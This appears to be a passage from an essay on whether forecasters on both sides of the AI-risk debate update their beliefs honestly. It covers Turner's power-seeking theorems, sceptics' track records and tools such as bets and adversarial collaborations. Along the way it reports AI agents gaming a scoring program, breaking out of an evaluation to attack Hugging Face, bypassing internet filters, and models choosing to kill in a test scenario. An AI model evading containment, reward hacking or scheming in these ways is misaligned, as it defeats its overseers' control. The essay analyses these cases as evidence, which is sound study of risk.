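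The release was mainly evidence about timing. A disappointing model is more likely if progress is slowing, but it is almost no evidence about whether people could control a much more capable one. Timing still bears on control, because more time allows more preparation. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, told the interviewer, "Thank God we have more time", which makes sense only if he thinks a much more capable model would be safer if it arrived later.

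An advocate who is relieved that GPT-5 made human-level AI seem further off should also lower her estimate of the risk. Suppose she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 30% if human-level AI arrives within five years and 20% if it takes longer. Before GPT-5 she put the chance of it arriving within five years at 60%, and afterwards at 40%. Her overall estimate should fall from 26% to 24%, a change too small for an interviewer to notice.

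The interviews therefore don't show whether the advocates were entrenched, because the event they were asked about should have changed little. Krishnan's conclusion was also premature, since by April 2026 the AI Futures Project was reporting that AI had improved at programming faster than the project had expected. Kokotajlo, who was one of the 20, has moved his dates earlier in response. Those who moved theirs later after GPT-5 should be just as ready to move them earlier, but most of the others have not published a series of dates to check.

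### The proposal to reconsider in 2028

When predicted dates keep moving, an obvious response is to fix one in advance. After *AI 2027* appeared, a writer on a forum popular with people alarmed about AI proposed that they should calm down and reconsider if 2028 came without a clear disaster. The writer suspected that old emotional wounds made some people receptive to predictions of doom, so the gloomiest ideas spread most easily.

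Others on the forum objected mainly to the year. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, and that according to something like 80% of the predictions on record, 2028 was too early to judge. Another expected growth in computing power to slow substantially by about 2030 if AI hadn't transformed the world by then, and thought 2032 or 2034 would be a more reasonable time to judge. The proposer seems to have accepted the criticism of the date but worried that a ten-year wait would suit anybody who didn't want to find out. Someone else pointed out that even if the predictions failed, this wouldn't show that emotional wounds had caused them.

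The critics were right about the year, but if 2028 passes without a catastrophe, that would still be some evidence against the risk. Forecasters who use the timing defence should likewise lose some confidence. Suppose a person thinks there is a 40% chance of an AI catastrophe, and a one in five chance that, if one is coming, it will happen by the end of 2028. If those years pass safely, the estimate should fall to about 35%. If the person had instead thought there was an even chance that the catastrophe would come by then, the estimate should fall to 25%.

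So the size of the change depends on what each person has said, and no single deadline suits the whole camp. People who rejected 2028 but gave a later year and a reason for it behaved as they should. Refusing to name any year or event would be a warning sign. So would quietly dropping the year when it arrives, though nobody can check for that yet.

### Alex Turner's reversals

Alex Turner spent years proving theorems about why AI might seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is about an imaginary agent that always takes the best possible action for its goal. Suppose such an agent can let someone switch it off, or stay on and go to any of three rooms. If its goal is picked at random, so that each of these four endings is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent will avoid being switched off in three cases out of four. With 99 rooms, it will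 do so in 99 cases out of 100. The theorems prove something similar for a wide range of situations.

In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) concluded that, since most goals conflict with ours, a real intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". But another researcher had told him in a public online exchange that he was studying the wrong thing, because perfectly optimal behaviour in a world like ours would need infinite computing power and so was a poor guide to systems that people could build. Turner disagreed at length. He later added a note under the same exchange saying that the critic had been "very right" and that ignoring him had been "a serious error".

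His criticism soon extended to the field. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) attacks the idea that AI will probably be a schemer, meaning a system that pretends to share our aims while pursuing others. One argument for this idea is that many more possible goals would lead a system to scheme than to be honest. Turner repeats a reply from other critics, which cites a network that researchers trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost all the possible rules that get those 992 right get most other sums wrong, so by the same reasoning the network should have failed on new problems, but it learned to add. Counting possibilities therefore doesn't show what training will produce. Turner noted that he had written two papers of irrelevant counting arguments himself and had "misdirected thousands of hours" to the theorems.

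Someone protecting an investment wouldn't have written that. On his website, turntrout, he still recommends a follow-up paper that relies less on perfect agents and has, he thinks, "a shot" at applying to realistic ones. He also listed dangers he still feared, including people deliberately turning AI into agents that carry out large projects, and governments misusing it. After withdrawing the arguments he thought were bad, he said he was more optimistic but gave no figure.

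Turner may have gone too far in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. One commenter said that the people best known for counting arguments had never meant the version he refuted, but conceded that this might be rationalising after the fact. Another described a danger the essay leaves out, in which companies train AI to achieve results for so long that it learns to pursue goals in all sorts of circumstances. Turner had said explicitly that he wasn't discussing systems that people train to act on their own. That limit matters more now that agents like those that attacked Hugging Face pursue a score on long tasks. The attack is therefore little evidence against his essay, which offers little reassurance about such agents.

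Other work suggests that his original idea should have been given a smaller role rather than abandoned. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that AI with almost any goal will want power. The claim is of little use for predicting what most agents will do, because one often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants. It is more useful for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. As with Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, the claim is strongest for systems that nobody can yet test.

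Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026, which could easily be read as a return to alarm. Williamson (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'* that Turner resigned over concerns similar to those of Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic with a warning about extinction. The article also quotes Turner as writing that many AI researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone.

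Turner (2026) gives a different account in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He says he left because Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose, with no binding rule against autonomous weapons or mass profiling. He had spent months trying to prevent this and had written a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Afterwards he declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed.

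A short passage in the essay does concern AI that acts against its makers. Turner writes that trained staff should read a system's written reasoning to catch deception, and that probably nobody would do this in a sealed military data centre. A rogue AI would find such a place attractive. This is compatible with his 2024 essay, which still favoured testing models for signs of scheming, so his resignation isn't evidence that he now thinks a catastrophe more likely. The resignation does show that he will give up a good salary over a principle, so money is a poor explanation for his opinions. He shows the fewest signs of entrenchment of the people considered here, although nobody can tell whether he changed his view by the right amount without figures from 2022, 2024 and 2026.

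### Becoming more alarmed after the swarm

Some people in the camp have become more alarmed. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is a forum post by someone who works for an AI safety organisation but had put the chance of catastrophe at only 5 to 15%. The writer had found Yudkowsky and Soares's book increasingly silly while helping to make a video about it, and had scoffed at the idea that an AI would break out of a laboratory during an evaluation. OpenAI's agents then did roughly that. The writer now considers serious loss of control "the default path", but thinks governments and the public will more likely than not turn away from it.

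To its credit, the post names the belief that failed and the evidence that changed it: the agents persisted in getting around their instructions, OpenAI had known little about what they were doing, and politicians now seem to have less time to react. The writer also admits to "heavily vibes based" judgements and to having wanted an emotionally tolerable position.

But changing one's mind isn't always a sign of independence. This writer moved towards a view that colleagues and employer already took seriously, so the change risked little. The danger is overreaction. The post gives no new figure, but moving from 10% to 40%, for example, would require evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. The attack may be weaker evidence than that if the agents were only trying to pass a test. Part of the writer's alarm came from OpenAI's conduct, which is separate evidence and could justify a further increase.

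The writer adds that reality is now ahead of *AI 2027*, because an AI capable of escaping appears in the scenario only in early 2027. A few months earlier, the scenario's authors had estimated that events were moving at about 65% of its pace. Both can be true, since the writer picked one milestone and the authors averaged over many, but anyone who is already frightened will notice the milestone that came early. This is not a case of entrenchment. Whether the new view is any better founded than the old one will depend on whether the writer reasons the question through, as the post promises, and doesn't just feel it.

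## Applying the checks to those who dismiss the risk

Some people dismiss the risk because they think AI won't become very capable, and others because they think capable AI won't be dangerous. These are separate claims, and each needs its own check. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Three AI Pills* that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what it will be able to do. The founders of Mechanize are an exception, since their dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is mainly about how a very capable AI would behave.

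A failed forecast about capability is weak evidence about whether capable AI would be dangerous, but it should still change a person's overall estimate of the risk. Suppose that in 2022 Victor, the invented sceptic, saw a 10% chance that AI would outdo people at most things this century, and a 20% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe. His estimate of the risk was 2%. If he raises the first figure to 60% over the next four years, the risk becomes 12%, even if he hasn't changed his mind about what capable AI would do. If he still says 2%, he must have cut the second figure from 20% to about 3%. An outsider should then ask what he has learned about the behaviour of capable AI. If he found a new argument just as the old one failed, and it supports exactly the same number, he may be entrenched.

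### Luu's audit of Ed Zitron

Ed Zitron is probably the most widely quoted AI sceptic. He has a newsletter with more than 80,000 subscribers, a popular podcast and a book on the way, and he runs a public relations firm. He writes mainly about whether the AI industry will ever make money and rarely about catastrophe, so his record is evidence only about the capability claim.

In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu checked how Zitron's forecasts had turned out. The table gives four of them. The last two come from extracts of Luu's audit that Tsai (2026) quotes in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*.

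| What Zitron said | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta is "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that its chief executive should lose his job | Gemini had 750 million by the deadline |
| Cursor, which makes a coding tool, would sell at a fire-sale price, and even $10 billion was implausible | It sold for $60 billion |
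| The AI bubble would burst by the end of June 2026 | It didn't |

Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without telling it to favour right or wrong ones, and then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He dropped some predictions that he thought ChatGPT had misread and others that no event could disprove. He also left out a forecast that OpenAI would either collapse within two years or raise a lot more money. OpenAI did raise more money, but Luu thought the forecast was uninformative because it was almost bound to come true.

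The Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasts, shows why he was right to leave it out. The score is the squared gap between the probability someone gave and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who gets ten predictions wrong at 99% confidence scores 0.98, close to the worst possible score of 1. Adding ninety safe predictions at 99%, such as that the sun will rise, lowers the average to about 0.10, much better than always saying 50%.

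Luu disclosed that he owns AI shares through index funds and has a few investments in start-ups, but doesn't work for an AI company or one of its suppliers. He also disclosed that he once failed a telephone interview at an AI laboratory. In 2015 he wrote that people underestimated how many jobs AI could do, and in 2022 he reviewed the forecasts of well-known futurists and found most of them wrong. He expects his post to contain several mistakes, and has already corrected one after a reader pointed out that a prediction he took to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5.

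The audit has weaknesses. ChatGPT may have picked the most memorable statements, and Luu started the work after seeing a post that mocked Zitron's record. He writes with open contempt and admits that reading so much bad reasoning made him careless. He also treats Zitron's insults as probabilities of nearly 100%, although saying that someone deserves to be fired isn't a numerical forecast. It would be more convincing if a team scored every dated prediction from a fixed period, as Luu more or less says himself, but the team would have to find a great many successes to show that Zitron's record is good.

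Some of the claims Luu criticises don't depend on forecasting. In January 2026 Zitron said that models could do basically the same things as a year earlier. Luu distrusts AI benchmarks and thinks METR's is meaningless, so he judged this claim by his own use of the models. With a few minutes of his time, he had got them to write a new text search engine, which he thinks would once have cost more than a million dollars.

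Zitron's defenders often say that he is just early. This timing defence can't help with a claim about what models could already do. According to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, when Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions, he said that he had learned a lot in the past two years. He didn't go on to name something he now believed less, which would have made this a good answer. Instead, Luu reports, he wrote that it wasn't very useful to attach dates to things, and he has made fewer dated predictions since.

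Zitron's arguments have also changed while his conclusion has stayed the same. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* compares his writing from 2024 and 2026. In 2024 he said that businesses weren't using AI, that it couldn't do much more than it already did, and that it wasn't getting much cheaper to run. The Argument says that AI as capable as GPT-4 now costs about a thousandth of what it did when GPT-4 was released, and that around 30% of the 500 largest American companies have contracts with a leading AI start-up. By 2026 Zitron was suggesting that the revenue figures were false.

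An accusation of fraud isn't automatically an ad hoc defence, because it can be checked against a company's accounts, and Zitron deserves credit for obtaining some. In 2026 he published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts, and his *The Silicon Valley Bubble (Part 2)* reports that the company took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion. That revenue averages about $1.1 billion a month. As one would expect, this falls between the roughly one third of a billion a month that OpenAI claimed at the end of 2024 and the $2 billion a month it claimed by March 2026. The audited figure can't confirm the March claim, but it makes it less likely that OpenAI invented its revenue numbers wholesale. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* argues more broadly that the leaked numbers don't fit the story he has been telling.

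AI companies are losing money, though, and Zitron was early in asking how anyone would pay for the losses. In its introduction to *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), the Carnegie Endowment calls his work on AI finances essential reading even for his critics. AI companies may yet go bankrupt, in which case he'll have been right about the investment. Sceptics in 1999 were similarly right about many internet shares, although any who thought the internet would go away were wrong.

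Zitron's statements about AI capability show signs of entrenchment. He denied improvements that anyone could observe, and his arguments changed while his conclusion stayed the same. None of this is relevant to whether a capable AI would be safe.

### LeCun and Marcus on language models

Yann LeCun's failed predictions are more interesting because he helped invent the technology. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that an object on a table obviously moves when you push the table, but that no text explains this. He concluded that a language model would never learn it, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, GPT-4 could answer such questions easily.

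In a debate in March 2023, he gave a mathematical reason for expecting language models to fail. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 1,000 tokens has about a 1 in 23,000 chance. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

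The formula is correct if errors are independent and the model never recovers from one. But a model that tests its work can recover. If it catches and corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.01% and the chance of getting through 1,000 tokens rises to 90%. Luu noted in 2024 that running a model in a loop until its program passed the tests could already produce decent code. Zitron overlooked this kind of correction when he believed that false statements by AI would hold it at its 2024 level. LeCun could say that training models to check themselves was a major redesign, but they still write one token at a time. Unless he defines "major redesign", he could apply the phrase to any improvement.

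The sceptics' most general explanation is that language models only recombine what they have read. ARC-AGI-3 tests this well because an AI must work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game by playing it, without instructions. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that the best leading model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March. In September it reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing models, and even that is hard to explain if models can only recombine what they have read.

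LeCun hasn't changed his main conclusion. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as saying in September that language models are "not a viable path" to human intelligence. He may be right. He has long argued that machines need to learn how the physical world works by observing it, and robots still can't do most household jobs. In January 2025, he also predicted that within five years nobody sensible would be using current language models as the main part of an AI system, a deadline that is still more than three years away.

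But he has founded a company to build an alternative to language models, so his money as well as his reputation now depends on their failure. His record on capability shows signs of entrenchment. Two of his explanations for why language models must fail have proved wrong, yet he seems no less sure of the conclusion. His critics can at least watch his company's results, which should eventually include machines that can do things language models can't.

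*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a March 2022 essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argued that neural networks were unreliable and that making them bigger might not help much. Its forecast of a wall was wrong. Image generators improved greatly within weeks, and GPT-4 arrived a year later, largely through more data and computing power.

Marcus has done better when his predictions were specific. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would end with seven to ten models at about GPT-4's level, no huge advance beyond it, price wars, and no solution to models stating falsehoods. Most of that came true, though critics could fairly object that OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model that autumn, a kind of model that produced many of the later gains. Marcus has also argued for decades that neural networks need other kinds of software around them. The best systems now use programming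 tools and search engines, and the gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how much the surrounding software can matter.

Marcus doubts the technology but doesn't dismiss its risks. In 2023 he signed the same open letter as Bengio and told the US Senate that AI needed a regulator. He thinks extinction is unlikely, but that unreliable AI can do great harm if enough people depend on it, so a less capable system isn't necessarily safer. His views on capability show signs of entrenchment, though weaker ones than LeCun's, because he puts dates on his forecasts and some of them come true. His views on danger show no such signs, since his position does nothing to protect his reputation as a sceptic.

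### "Not real reasoning" and "not AGI"

When an AI passes a test, somebody usually says it wasn't really reasoning, or that it still isn't AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever people can). This reply is an ad hoc defence unless it adds a claim that anyone could check.

In *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, Zitron tells IT Brew that benchmarks are "rigged", and that models may have got better at coding but are still mindless machines that write code "with no intention". His complaint about benchmarks can be tested by giving a model new problems that it couldn't have been trained on. His complaint about intention can't be tested, because he doesn't say what a program written with intention would do differently.

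ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* makes a milder claim, that performance on particular tasks can't settle what intelligence is. This is reasonable as philosophy but would be a poor reason for calm, because AI could be dangerous before philosophers agree on a definition. The article doesn't use the claim that way, and says that AI can cause major harm without ambitions of its own.

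A stricter definition is fair if the person gave it before the result came in. In September, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI (Expansión, *AGI has arrived*, 2026). In 2022 he had already defined AGI as intelligence with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a person's, and had listed things it should be able to do by 2029, such as working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. If Astra can't do that, he is applying his 2022 standard by saying so.

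It can also be fair to replace a test that AI has passed. François Chollet, who created the first ARC test in 2019, has since helped produce two harder ones. He says AGI will have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Each new test is therefore an honest attempt to find such tasks, and he has said what would end the series. AI took about five years to beat the first test, but scores on the third rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in about six months. A sceptic who uses this definition should be getting less confident as AI makes faster progress on new tests, even if she can always think of another one.

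The writer Freddie deBoer sets a different standard. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, he says he'll take extreme claims seriously when people can show him AI doing those things now, and won't accept predictions. This is a healthy rule for claims about capability, because AI companies can satisfy it by producing results. But nobody can satisfy it in time for claims about catastrophe, because the demonstration would be the catastrophe. He does offer a three-year wager on AI's effects, so he evidently accepts that some claims about the future can be tested.

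Definitions of terms like "reasoning" matter less to whether AI is dangerous than to other questions about it. Hugging Face's engineers had to deal with the same break-in whether or not the agents were really reasoning.

### LeCun, Ng and the founders of Mechanize on danger

LeCun had a separate argument against the danger long before ChatGPT, so he can't have invented it when his forecasts about language models failed. In a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he argued that people want to dominate each other because evolution made them social animals competing for rank, and that an AI would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. The obvious reply is that power is useful for most goals, so an AI could seek it without a drive to dominate.

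The closest he has come to saying what would worry him was in 2024, when he wrote that before rushing to control machines much smarter than people, researchers needed the beginnings of a design for one smarter than a house cat. This is a poor warning sign, because a machine could become dangerous in one way while remaining less intelligent than a cat in others. A cat can judge a jump better than any language model, for example, but it can't find a flaw in a company's software.

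LeCun blames the Hugging Face break-in on bad containment. He may well be right, but anyone can give that explanation after an AI escapes. If he described in advance a standard of containment that he expected to hold, an escape from it would count against him. Until he does, we can't test whether he is entrenched about danger.

Andrew Ng, whose letter on other people's motives came up earlier, said in 2015 that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison relied on the problem being very far off. That assumption has since become much harder to defend, so the remark is now a weaker reason to dismiss the risk.

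In 2023 Ng gave GPT-4 a pretend function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that humans cause them. GPT-4 wouldn't use the function, however he worded his requests. Ng deserves credit for running the test, but the result is weak evidence. If 95% of models would refuse such a crude request when advanced AI is safe, and 85% would when it isn't, a refusal favours safety by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. Anyone who counts this result should also count the models that chose to kill in Anthropic's scenario. Ng hasn't said how many such results would change his mind, so his case is untestable too.

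The founders of Mechanize come closer to committing themselves. In their attack on Yudkowsky and Soares, Barnett and colleagues also said that the risks they found most plausible were those with precedents in existing systems, such as sycophancy and reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating). They expect AI to progress gradually, and compared this to using genetic engineering to make humans smarter over many generations, which would give a society time to see what was going wrong.

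Eight months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to fool a scoring program. Barnett and his co-authors would have predicted this kind of reward hacking, but nothing in their essay suggests that hundreds of agents would organise it together. Their example of genetic engineering is less reassuring than it looks, because a human generation takes about 25 years, while an AI company can replace a model in a few months. They also say there is no reason to think that a superintelligent AI will face inputs chosen to make it misbehave, but an AI that runs anything valuable will attract people who want to trick it, as banks do.

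From what they say, they should worry if an AI is caught plotting against people in general, if AI suddenly becomes much more powerful, or if a fault keeps coming back after engineers have tried to fix it. The first two haven't happened. Their record so far shows no signs of entrenchment, but it is short, and their company depends on their being right.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

In their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful case against drastic action on AI risk. By "normal" they mean something like electricity or the internet, which changed the world slowly and under human control.

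In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate three stages: researchers invent methods, companies build applications from them, and people and organisations adopt the applications. The last stage is slow, because a hospital or a bank has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They think a growing share of human work will consist of controlling machines as the machines take on more tasks. They recommend making society more resilient, and argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for example by concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

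Narayanan is less dismissive of the risk than people on either side sometimes suppose. He told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people are studying them. He and Kapoor said in 2025 that they had tried to make predictions that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology, although they gave no probabilities.

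Those predictions have had mixed results. Methods have improved very quickly, and AI may now be speeding up its own development. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports METR's guess that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. That guess depends on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of ability. Other researchers point out that AI can still automate only short pieces of research and that each advance takes more resources than the last. Even if METR is right, its guess concerns the first stage, while Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is mainly about the third. The contracts with large companies show that adoption has begun quickly, but signing a contract takes much less time than reorganising a business around AI.

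The pair have also added something new to their view. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reports that they and several colleagues proposed measuring AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. If reliability catches up, one of the obstacles they expect to slow adoption will be gone. Anyone can check whether it has caught up, which makes the addition a progressive change in Lakatos's terms.

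A later restatement of their view is harder to test. According to 4o4-ai's *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, a third-party summary, they now describe it as a causal claim that AI does good and harm when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Many readers reportedly find this almost true by definition. But the July attack seems to contradict it, since the agents were in a test inside OpenAI and no customer had deployed them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving thousands of agents a way to reach the internet amounts to deployment. But if "deployment" covers any occasion when an AI can affect the outside world, harm could hardly happen at any other time, and the claim would rule nothing out.

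Kapoor and Narayanan have a good deal at stake in their thesis, since they named their newsletter after it and are expanding it into a book. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, says their view is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its author admits to wanting this too. That wish may explain the view's popularity, but it isn't evidence about how Kapoor and Narayanan reached it. Most of their record shows no signs of entrenchment, but if they stretch the word "deployment" to cover July's attack, that would be the first sign.

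### Accidents followed by repairs

The best reply these people can make is that the incidents of 2026 look like the early history of any powerful technology. Steam boilers exploded and aircraft crashed, and engineers found the causes and changed the designs. Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, describes how security experts read the July attack this way, attributing it to a badly sealed test environment, exposed passwords and agents with more access than they needed. A competent company can fix all of these.

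Others concluded that the same events had crossed a threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 on its scale for loss of control, because the models had acted against real systems in ways nobody had specifically authorised. This reading is compatible with the view that containment was bad, since bad containment explains only how the agents got out.

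The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who coined it after the Three Mile Island accident. The term is less comforting than it sounds, because Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen occasionally in systems whose many parts affect each other quickly and in ways nobody can follow. He also argued that extra safety devices can make things worse by adding more parts, and he thought the right response to the risks of nuclear power was to abandon it.

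An accident followed by a repair is also weak evidence for either camp, because both should expect many of them before AI is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Whether repairs keep up with the growth in AI use would be better evidence. If the hours that AI agents work grow tenfold in a year while engineers halve the number of serious incidents per hour, there will be five times as many serious incidents. Flying became safer because the accident rate fell faster than traffic grew. It also helped that no single crash could kill everybody, so engineers always had another chance.

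OpenAI had to make further repairs within months. Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that on 20 September an agent in training got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can point out that this escape was far smaller than July's and that OpenAI stopped it without an outside company raising the alarm. Someone who disagrees can reply that it still happened two months after the July escape gave OpenAI every reason to check its safeguards.

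## Tests agreed in advance, and ways to make a change of mind easier

The two sides can argue indefinitely about OpenAI's September escape because both already know what happened. If each had written down in August what it expected, and how much a surprise would change its view, they would have much less to argue about. Such commitments can range from a ten-minute note to a study lasting months, though people can cheat at all of them.

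### Promises, blind judgements and bets

The cheapest test is to name an observation that would lower one's credence, and say by how much. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give an example of what this looks like in numbers. Someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. She names an event that she thinks has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and says she would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. These figures have to average out to what she believes now:

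0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

If she said she would either drop to 6.2% or stay at 25%, the probability-weighted average would be about 21%, so she ought to be at 21% already.

The easiest way to cheat is to name an event that will never happen. Daniel, the invented campaigner, might promise to drop from 95% to 1% if someone proved mathematically that AI is safe. That promise shows little open-mindedness if he thinks the chance of such a proof is one in a thousand, because he then expects to learn almost nothing from waiting for it.

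A test that takes slightly more effort is to judge a study's method before seeing its result, as reviewers did when they accepted the plan for the replication on sunk time. For example, before a company tests a new model for deception, people from both camps could say whether the test is any good and what a pass or a fail would mean. An alarmed researcher may think a pass would show little because models can detect when they are being tested. That objection is reasonable beforehand but much less convincing if she first thinks of it after the model has passed.

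People can get round an agreement on tests by approving only those whose results they can guess, or by claiming to have found a fatal flaw once the result is out. Real flaws are sometimes found late, as the impossible tasks in ExploitGym were. So the two sides should also agree on someone to decide, without knowing the result, whether a late objection voids the test.

Even after a result is known, people can ask how they would have treated the opposite result. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tried this in *Considering the opposite*, in two experiments with 150 participants. In one experiment, participants weighed new evidence on a social issue, and in the other they tested an impression of somebody's personality. Prompting people to consider the opposite reduced their bias more than telling them to be as fair as possible.

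It can be reasonable to trust a report more or less depending on its result. Ana, who was 80% sure that safety training leaves hidden dangerous habits, was right to think it 52% likely that a report finding none was unsound. If the same report had found such habits, she should have put that figure at 21%. But a specific fault is equally serious whatever the result. If she objects that the researchers tested only six models, but would have accepted six had they agreed with her, she is applying a double standard. To test herself for this, she has to imagine how she would have reacted to the opposite result, and she may flatter herself. A colleague could check by giving two reviewers the same report with opposite results.

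Bets make exaggeration expensive. If Daniel thinks some event has an 80% chance of happening by 2028 and Victor, the invented sceptic, thinks the chance is 20%, each should expect to win $60 on average from an even $100 bet. If one of them refuses, he may not believe his own figure, though he may just dislike gambling.

Betting on the catastrophe works badly because nobody could collect. A common way round this is for the sceptic to pay first. For example, Victor, the sceptic, gives Daniel $100 now, and Daniel pays back $200 in ten years if humanity is still here. But that is a loan at about 7% a year. If a bank would lend Daniel $100 at 5%, he would owe only $163 after ten years, and he wouldn't have to repay the bank after an extinction either. He could therefore turn Victor down without doubting his own thesis, or accept because he needed the cash.

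Bets on nearer events avoid this problem, but the loser can still dismiss the result, as Ehrlich did when he called metal prices marginal after losing to Simon. Bettors should therefore write down how each result would change their credence in the main thesis. A commentator with a large audience may also be happy to lose $1,000 for the publicity.

The most demanding test is an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such collaborations. Most found it harder than ordinary research. About a third said they had changed their views, about a quarter said they had not, and the rest gave more complicated answers. One said that people don't change their minds much but become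 a little more open.

These figures are probably too encouraging, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Participants can cheat by dropping out, by insisting on a design in which no result could count against their view, or by agreeing with the other side at the end that the matter is complicated.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023 for the Forecasting Research Institute. They recruited 11 "skeptics" who had previously put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of these were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. They also recruited 11 "concerned" researchers, whom they expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They found these researchers partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, the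 foundation that paid for the study.

An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Participants read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, they also had a call with someone from the other group, in which each was asked to summarise the other's view.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
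| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median chance of catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of estimates, after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median chance by 2100 of AI that beats people at nearly all economically useful thinking | 90% | 88% |
| Median year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Median chance of some very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

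The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 points to 20, but the discussions explain little of that change. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because politicians and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned understanding a relevant fact better, namely how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, excluding one who had mistyped the original figure.

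The participants and the team proposed about 250 questions that might explain the disagreement and that events would mostly settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said such a finding would worry them. The concerned group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. But judging by the participants' own figures, learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%.

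One reader of the report asked whether "avoiding shutdown" in that question meant renting computers from several cloud companies, so that a new copy could start whenever someone deleted the old one, or breaking into secured computers, which is much harder. In 2030, each side could still claim to have won under a different reading.

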